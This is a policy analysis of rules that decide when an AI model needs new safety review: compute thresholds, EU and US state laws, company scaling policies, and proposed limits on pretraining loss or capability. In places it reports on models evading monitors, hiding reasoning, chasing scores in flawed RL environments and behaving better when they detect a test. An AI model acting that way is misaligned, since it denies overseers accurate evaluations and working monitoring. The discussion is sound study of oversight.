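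California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work on the recommendations with the Legislature from January. Under such a law, a developer could not avoid every requirement by keeping a model below 10^26 FLOP, though small companies would bear some of the costs that thresholds spare them.

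For companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, a rule based on company size is the best of these remedies. It would cover them however little compute their next models used, and regulators would not have to reconstruct a training run to know whether a duty applied. A revenue test alone would miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing on sale, but a test based on research spending would cover it.

Company size is a much weaker test for models whose weights anyone can download. The computing for R1's post-training cost about $294,000, so a small team could do something similar on a published base model without coming near any of the proposed limits on revenue, spending or staff.

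## Rules that ask whether a model is new or modified

Other rules require a review when a developer releases a new model or changes an old one enough. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide how much change makes a model new, and who is responsible when someone other than the original developer makes the change.

### One model from pretraining onwards

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission's reading of the AI Act. Under them, a model's life cycle begins with the large pretraining run that builds its general abilities. Small experimental runs beforehand do not count. Any later work on the model by the same company, or on its behalf, is treated as part of the same model, both before and after release.

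This definition is broad. On a natural reading, DeepSeek's V3 chat model, R1-Zero, R1 and V3.2 are all one model because they descend from V3's pretraining run, even though V3.2 has a different attention mechanism. DeepSeek-V4 is a new model because DeepSeek pretrained it from scratch, and it would have been new even with V3's exact architecture.

Successors that count as one model are still subject to scrutiny. If the model has systemic risk, its developer must assess it throughout its life, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. The developer must also keep a running total of training compute, which doesn't restart if the model is renamed, so further RL can push a model over 10^25 FLOP after its release.

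The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### The one-third test for outsiders

If a company modifies another company's model, the Commission treats it as the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses training compute as an indicator of this, so the modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, notes that this threshold never applies to the original provider.

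If a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed number instead. That number is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The Commission normally regards a language model as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on a given amount of text takes more compute with a larger model. A fixed limit would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size.

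A modifier that exceeds the threshold takes on duties limited to its own changes, such as documenting them and summarizing the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must assess and reduce those risks itself. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effect of such a large change.

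Suppose an outside developer downloads DeepSeek-V3-Base and repeats the RL that produced R1-Zero. Pretraining the base took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 1.1 × 10^24. The RL took roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.4% of pretraining, and would have to run more than 80 times as long to reach the threshold. The percentage is higher when measured in GPU hours, but still far below a third. The developer would not become a provider, even though the same training made the model far better at competition mathematics.

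The RL compute would be closer to the threshold if DeepSeek had kept the size of the base model and its training data secret. The fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about 33 times lower, would then apply, and the RL compute would be about 40% of it. An outsider could therefore face a much stricter test only because the original developer disclosed less.

More recent training recipes come closer to the one-third threshold. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute to post-train V3.2 as it did to pretrain it, and xAI reported that RL for Grok 4 used about as much compute as pretraining. An outside developer who modified a model using Grok 4's ratio of RL to pretraining compute would easily exceed the threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed it at present and describes the test as forward-looking.

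R1-Zero suggests that a share of compute is the wrong measure, whatever the percentage. Even a 1% threshold would have missed it but covered long, harmless fine-tuning on material such as legal documents. The European Commission could still argue that a modification that used little compute had changed a model significantly, because the one-third figure is only indicative. However, the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider and says that most fine-tuning falls below it. A small company that read this would reasonably conclude that it had no new duties.

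A good argument for leniency is that many people fine-tune open models and few of them could carry out a serious risk assessment. A threshold based on measured abilities would also exempt most of them, because most fine-tuning does not produce a model like R1.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The EU also has a rule for when a developer can rely on an earlier assessment. It appears in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that developers of models with systemic risk can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory can compare its model with a "safe reference model", which must normally have passed a full risk assessment. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards.

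For each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, the new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause that kind of harm.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk.
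3. No known difference between the models could foreseeably raise the risk materially. The differences to consider include "relevant architectural details", abilities, behavioural tendencies and safeguards.

A model that qualifies does not need independent external evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, its developer is also excused from the updated report otherwise due every six months for its most capable models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, it has much less work to do for those two.

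Architecture is one factor in this test, but a model with a different architecture can still qualify. If the conditions applied to DeepSeek's models, the company could probably rely on V3.1-Terminus's assessment for V3.2-Exp, which replaced full attention with sparse attention but scored about the same overall. It could not rely on V3's assessment for R1, although the two have identical architectures, because R1 scored far higher in mathematics and programming and jailbreaks succeeded against it much more often.

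The test has two weaknesses. First, the developer makes the comparison itself, and the third condition covers only differences the developer knows about. Second, any model on the market when the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment, unless there is another reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The second condition limits this weakness, since a model that relies on such a reference can hardly be more capable than one from mid-2025.

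### Substantial modification in California and New York

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a transparency report before or at the release of a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define substantial modification. Each large frontier developer must explain in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, and must follow that framework.

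This lets companies adapt the criterion as training methods change, but it also lets them choose a convenient one. Critics can examine the criterion once it is published. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million do not have to publish a framework, so the law leaves the term undefined for them. Their reports also do not need to cover catastrophic risk, only basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

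The RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's wording on modified models almost exactly. The governor signed this amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to carry it out and has a section on rulemaking, so New York may be able to define substantial modification later without a new statute.

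Both laws define a frontier developer as someone who has used or intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. On a plain reading, someone who downloads a model above the threshold and adds a small amount of RL is not a frontier developer and so has no reporting duty.

#### Distilled models

Distillation is hard to cover with any rule based on lineage, because the new model learns from the old one's outputs and may contain none of its weights. New York's original bill tried to cover it with a $5 million clause, described in Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), but the amended definitions leave distillation out. The original bill also required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could be modified or run with more compute. The amended law does not include this in its list of what a framework must contain.

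The lost clause was weaker than it looks because its $5 million limit was high. At $2 per GPU hour, that buys 2.5 million hours, nearly as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. R1's entire post-training cost about a seventeenth of the limit. A company could therefore have transferred a good deal of ability to a smaller model without coming near it.

Hooker raised the question in 2024 of how much of an original model's compute counts towards a model distilled from it. The European Commission has settled this for the EU. The developer doesn't have to count the compute that trained the original model, but must count the compute used to generate private training data, including examples it discards. A developer that starts from existing weights must count all the compute behind those weights.

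Suppose a company trains a small model from scratch on the outputs of another company's model. The original took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The small model takes 8 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate the outputs, so it stays below the European threshold of 10^25. If the company had instead cut down the original network and continued training it, the total would have been 5.8 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, even if the resulting model had the same abilities.

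### If the original developer runs the same training

The one-third test would apply to an outsider but not to DeepSeek, the original developer. The table shows what each set of rules would require if DeepSeek ran R1-Zero's RL stage today and released the result. The middle column shows R1-Zero's actual case, with total training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The last column assumes a base model above the relevant threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the two states.

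| Rules | Base below the threshold | Base above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Same model; keep its documentation current | Same model; keep assessing its risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Does not apply | Full risk assessment before release if abilities change materially |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Do not apply | New transparency report if the developer's criteria are met |

The AI Act waives the documentation in the middle column for some open-source models, so DeepSeek might have had very few obligations in Europe. The Commission could also designate the model as having systemic risk because of its abilities, which would move it into the last column.

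For models above the threshold, the Code of Practice handles this case best. Samwald and colleagues list further post-training, new tools and more inference compute among the changes that can undermine an earlier finding that a model's risks are acceptable. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed model. A material change in what the model can do or tends to do triggers this requirement, however little compute caused it. Under the one-third test, an outsider who made the same change to the same model would have no obligations.

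The Code partly closes that gap by requiring evaluators to match the skill of likely misusers, including by fine-tuning the model. An evaluator who applied this standard to an open base model would try some RL before judging it safe. But V3-Base was below the threshold, so the Code would not have required anyone to run that test.

### When companies re-evaluate their own models

The largest developers also have voluntary frameworks that determine when they test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's used to require a comprehensive assessment of any model that had four times the effective compute of the last model assessed, or that had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Effective compute adjusts raw compute for better algorithms, so a model trained with the same FLOP as the last one, but by a method worth four times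 the compute, would meet the first condition.

Anthropic had no good way to measure the effect of post-training, so it used elapsed time instead. This was sensible, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet show. Their pretraining losses were equal, so an estimate of effective compute based on loss would have missed the later model's large gain in capability, but their releases were eight months apart, long enough for the second condition to apply. But a fixed period works badly when progress speeds up. From late 2025, Anthropic's models gained 23 points a year, or more than 11 points in six months.

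Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this rule with Risk Reports, which cover the company's models together and come out every three to six months. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how that model changes the latest analysis. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the reports and provides for external review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the extra transparency but points out that it rests largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. The new rule no longer depends on calculating effective compute, which outsiders could not check, but it relies more on the company's judgement of what counts as significantly more capable.

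OpenAI changed its rules in a similar way. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The April 2025 version covers new frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only OpenAI staff use them, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models if their abilities rise unexpectedly. This last provision works only if OpenAI routinely tests minor updates too, because it has to run some tests to discover an unexpected rise.

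Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 framework requires a risk assessment before a new frontier model's first external release. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

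All three companies therefore replaced fixed multiples of effective compute with judgements about capability. An RL run like R1-Zero's would probably require a new assessment under any of the current frameworks, because the gain was so large. However, each framework covers only the company's own models, and the company can rewrite it at any time.

### Architecture is never a trigger by itself

None of these laws, guidelines or company frameworks requires a review solely because a developer changed a model's architecture. OpenAI's 2023 reference to a major algorithmic breakthrough, which it has since removed, came closest. It could have covered a new architecture such as the Transformer, but also a new way of training an existing one.

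Architecture is a secondary factor in the EU code. It counts when a model is compared with a reference model, and every signatory must describe it to the EU's AI Office. Samwald and colleagues also ask signatories to report novel architectures that materially improve computational efficiency or capability, and to say if a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read. A developer that moved to hidden reasoning would therefore be asked to report the change. But developers submit the report when they release the model, so the AI Office would not have time to object beforehand.

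This omission does little harm for most redesigns. Sparse attention left DeepSeek's scores almost unchanged, and a redesign that made a model much more capable would normally show up in the tests these rules already require. Hidden reasoning is the main exception because it can weaken monitoring without raising any score.

### Approving changes in advance: medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has decided for decades when a changed medical device needs a new review. Its usual rule requires a new submission if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if the device's intended use changes in a major way. Manufacturers of machine-learning software want to retrain their products often, but a full submission each time would be slow. Congress therefore authorized the FDA in December 2022 to approve predetermined change control plans, and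 the agency issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled software two years later.

In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. Any other change falls under the usual rule.

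The manufacturer of a hypothetical program that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new types of scanner and release each update only if it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. Under that plan, the manufacturer could not release an update that found only 93%, even if the architecture had not changed.

A language-model developer could write a similar plan. For example, it could propose further RL on programming, with release allowed only if the model stays below set scores on tests of hacking and biological knowledge. The Code of Practice already requires parts of such a plan, since signatories must name the foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would fail and describe how they expect to develop the model over the next six months. But a regulator would still have to approve the plan beforehand, and the AI Office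 has no such role under the Code.

The comparison fails because a general-purpose model isn't limited to one intended use. A stroke detector has one task, and its errors on labelled scans measure much of the harm it could do. Training a general-purpose model for one purpose can change its behaviour elsewhere. DeepSeek trained R1 mainly to reason better, but R1 also became much easier to jailbreak than V3. A plan that set limits only for mathematics and programming would have allowed that change. For some risks, such as a model evading its developer's control, nobody has a test as direct as counting missed strokes.

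Device manufacturers also know fairly well what retraining on more scans will do, whereas GPT-3's developers did not know about many of its skills until the public found them. And a plan binds only the company that wrote it. A manufacturer can control which version of its software a hospital runs, but anyone who downloads V3-Base can repeat R1's training without a plan and still use far less than a third of the original compute.

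## Proposals to limit pretraining loss or measured capability

Rules based on compute or lineage depend on how a developer made a model. In late 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic instead proposed limits on the result, either on how well the base model predicts text or on what the finished model can do. One reason is that compute predicts a model's ability less well than it used to. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, even with no limit on the speed of its research.

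### Pachocki's limit on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone, and would then set the next limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the passage. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects today's main ways of auditing alignment to get worse as loss falls.

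Loss sums up broad ability in one number, and unlike a benchmark, it has no maximum score. A developer can measure it before RL begins, and it can indicate abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Pachocki expects transformative new abilities once loss on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the recent rate that Cotra and Denain estimated, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. At the pre-2026 rate, reaching those levels would take about 17 and 28 months. Developers may therefore have very little time to agree on a first limit.

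Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki raises himself:

1. Losses from different companies are hard to compare.
2. Loss is detached from evaluations that developers can act on.
3. Loss leaves out progress made outside pretraining.
4. Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach.

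Loss can probably be compared fairly across models that split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their average loss per token and would make them seem closer to any fixed limit. Adding up each model's loss over the same text corrects for this. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, and another splits it into 300 tokens with an average of 0.75, both total 225, so they predict the passage equally well. Larsen and colleagues think a neutral third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

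Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to judge how big a reduction in loss is. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.65, lowering the loss from 0.732 to 0.70 removes 39% of the avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.40, the same reduction removes 10%.

O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, considers the second difficulty decisive, because how well a model compresses text doesn't predict what an AI agent will do with access to other people's software. O'Shei would instead test task performance and safety behaviour in isolated environments.

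Eight days after Pachocki's post, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the general idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before developers pass each threshold. In a comment on the piece, Downes (2026) reads this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The complaint has some merit, because Pachocki leaves the industry to set the first limit and does not say who would enforce it.

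### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to setting a limit on it: loss misses gains from RL, developers can manipulate it, and the limit would push them towards heavier RL.

A limit on pretraining loss gives developers a reason to make a model look worse than it is, which is much easier than their usual aim of making it look better. They could raise the measured loss by changing the learning-rate schedule, adding a second training objective, switching to an objective other than next-token prediction, or letting the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. These changes need not weaken the model after RL, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a higher one costs the company almost nothing. To lower a capability score, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and Kaplan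 thinks auditors could detect that lie more easily than a manipulated loss.

Larsen and colleagues share the worry. Auditors who read the training code and data would notice a crude trick, such as training a model never to write the letter Z. They could also train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. But some cases have no clear answer, such as when a developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, even if that made its ordinary loss worse.

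Kaplan's third objection is that developers under a loss limit would take smaller, cheaper base models and train them much harder with RL. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, which are simulated tasks that models practise on. An environment with a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

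To support the claim that better base models are safer, Kaplan gives results from automated alignment audits of four Claude models that went through post-training together. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. The score was 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being in a test, so it may simply have behaved better under observation. The comparison also varies the base model and not the amount of RL, so it can't show that heavier RL would have made any of the four worse.

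Better base models may also be harder to monitor, a risk Kaplan acknowledges. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan replies that monitors will improve along with the base models. That may not be enough, since Cheng, Kwa and Parikh (2025) found in *Early Results on Monitorability in QA Settings* that small models can learn to evade larger monitors.

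Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track three other things:

- a capability score for the finished model, such as the ECI
- the model's ability to evade monitoring, measured with targeted tests
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far people remain involved in it

Independent evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, would check the results. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to having such evaluators. Outsiders cannot test a company's strongest models before release. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3 on the company's internal index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best Claude model available to customers.

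### Amodei's waiting period

Kaplan's measurements could also support a proposal from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower capability gains so that work on risks could keep up. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlines legislation under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Mowshowitz lists the outline's five principles in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own stronger successors.

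A waiting period would give evaluators time to test a model before it sped up research, without stopping the company from training or selling it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own frontier models. It has separately delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect this delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

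The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". On Anthropic's index, Fable 5 scored 169.9, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. If the wait applied only to gains of more than 5 points over the previous model, neither gain would trigger it, although they add up to 9.5 points. Comparing each new model with the last one that went through a wait would prevent this.

### GPT-4.5 and o3 under each rule

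OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and o3 two months apart in 2025. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 versus 0.902), but o3 had a higher AECI score (149 versus 137). The table shows the result of applying each kind of rule to both models, using invented limits.

| Rule | GPT-4.5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| No loss below 0.89 | Stopped | Allowed |
| No loss below 0.905 | Stopped | Stopped, as are GPT-4o and o1 |
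| No AECI score above 145 | Allowed | Stopped |
| No loss below 0.89 and no score above 145 | Stopped | Stopped |
| Wait after a gain of over 5 points on the company's best model | No wait | Wait before use in research |

o3 was the more capable model, but any limit on loss alone that stopped it would also stop GPT-4.5, so Kaplan's objection holds for loss used by itself. A limit on the score alone would stop o3 whenever it stopped GPT-4.5. Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements", which could include a capability score.

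The case for stopping GPT-4.5 is also better than it first appears, because a developer can always train a base model further. The kind of RL that produced o3 might have turned GPT-4.5 into something stronger than o3. A low loss indicates that potential before anyone has developed it. Whether the rule is wrong to stop GPT-4.5 depends on whether it is meant to limit what a model can do now or what it could soon become.

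### Progress that accumulates behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which developers train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They think it would help, but less than some alternatives. One of their main worries is that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them in a large model. If a company then broke the limit, or the industry relaxed it, capabilities could jump. Someone could also steal the unused methods.

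Ho and colleagues' rate gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. If the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, a developer could gain the equivalent of 2.7 times as much compute in a single step after one year under a limit. A rival with the stolen methods could match the last permitted model with 37% of its compute. The jump might be smaller, because the benefits of some improvements, such as the Transformer, become clear only in large runs, and the limit would prevent those runs.

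Almost every way of slowing AI can lead to faster progress later. A company that moves chips out of research can move them back, and a waiting period leaves a stronger model ready for use when it ends. Larsen and colleagues argue that accumulated progress makes a limit harmful only if the later acceleration outweighs the time gained. A limit on pretraining loss should also lead to somewhat less unused progress than a limit on general capability, because post-training can continue.

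But that freedom also weakens the limit. Ivanov infers from open-weight models that a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build stronger systems despite the cap. They see this as a reason to add further limits, and would count it against the proposal only if an agreement on loss crowded out better rules. They think a first working standard would more likely make later ones easier. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

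### What a capability trigger needs

A capability limit works only if the score reflects the model's best performance. Evaluators need to give the model enough time to reason, suitable tools, repeated attempts and perhaps some extra training. Test settings already affect comparisons between companies. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Fable would have exceeded a limit of 178 and Astra would not, possibly only because of the settings.

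Evaluators can also run out of hard tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on reproducing research results where AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which is near the longest METR can measure without new tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Loss has a clear advantage here because better models keep reaching lower loss on the same text.

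How much AI speeds up research is even harder to measure. Public benchmarks cannot show it, so regulators would need evidence from inside companies and would have to interpret it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies individual researchers are more than twice as productive. Whether Anthropic met a trigger set at a fourfold speed-up could therefore depend on whether regulators counted merged code or researcher productivity.

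A model may also behave differently in a test. For *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a METR note from November, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that an environment looked fake or that a task was a honeypot, a trap that tempts a model to misbehave. This makes a reassuring result weaker evidence, especially in Kaplan's proposed tests of monitor evasion, though it doesn't prove that the models behave better in alignment tests than in real use. Evaluators can use extra training to help find a hidden ability, but not to learn whether good behaviour continues outside the test.

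The rule must also state when in training to measure. Loss is best measured at the end of pretraining, because readings from midway through a run are misleadingly high. Capability keeps changing after pretraining. R1-Zero improved so much during RL that a test of its base model would have greatly understated its final capability. Small amounts of training can matter too. METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning four reasoning models on small datasets raised their average ability to control their written reasoning on other tasks from 2.9% to 8.8%.

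A capability trigger therefore requires developers to test a model at set intervals during RL, and again before using it internally. If scores rise by 23 points a year, as Anthropic's recently did, they could rise nearly 6 points between quarterly tests, so developers would need a warning level at least that far below the limit. Testing only at release would be too late, because developers can have more capable models internally than the ones they have released. By September, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 181.8, higher than any Claude model it had released by early December.

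### Objections to limiting models at all

Some critics think limiting models is the wrong approach, whatever the measure. In a reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that research itself needs to be limited, because otherwise algorithmic progress accumulates and a theft could suddenly end the slowdown. Stein-Perlman adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. That objection applies to any limit that ends when a safety milestone is reached, including Pachocki's. For example, a successor to today's monitors might pass every available test and still fail on a more capable model.

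Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the alternative that Stein-Perlman prefers. Each company would record how it uses its chips, and a rule would limit the share used to make AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have built GPT-4.5 and o3, but probably later.

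It is also hard to define what this approach would limit, because an experiment on safety can improve a model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. Someone would still have to decide which work counts, but a company couldn't avoid the rule by moving its effort from pretraining to RL.

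Others propose a pause instead of a limit. Davidmanheim would halt all training until developers have agreed on rules. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and therefore wants a pause in AI research followed by an attempt at an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If a year or two is enough, a waiting period or a temporary limit could provide much of the time needed.

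Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Companies have the same conflict of interest when they choose how to measure progress. OpenAI proposed a limit on loss using a test made from its own code, and Anthropic responded with scores from an index it calculates itself. Evaluators inside the companies could check those numbers, but someone independent would still have to choose the tests and set the limits.
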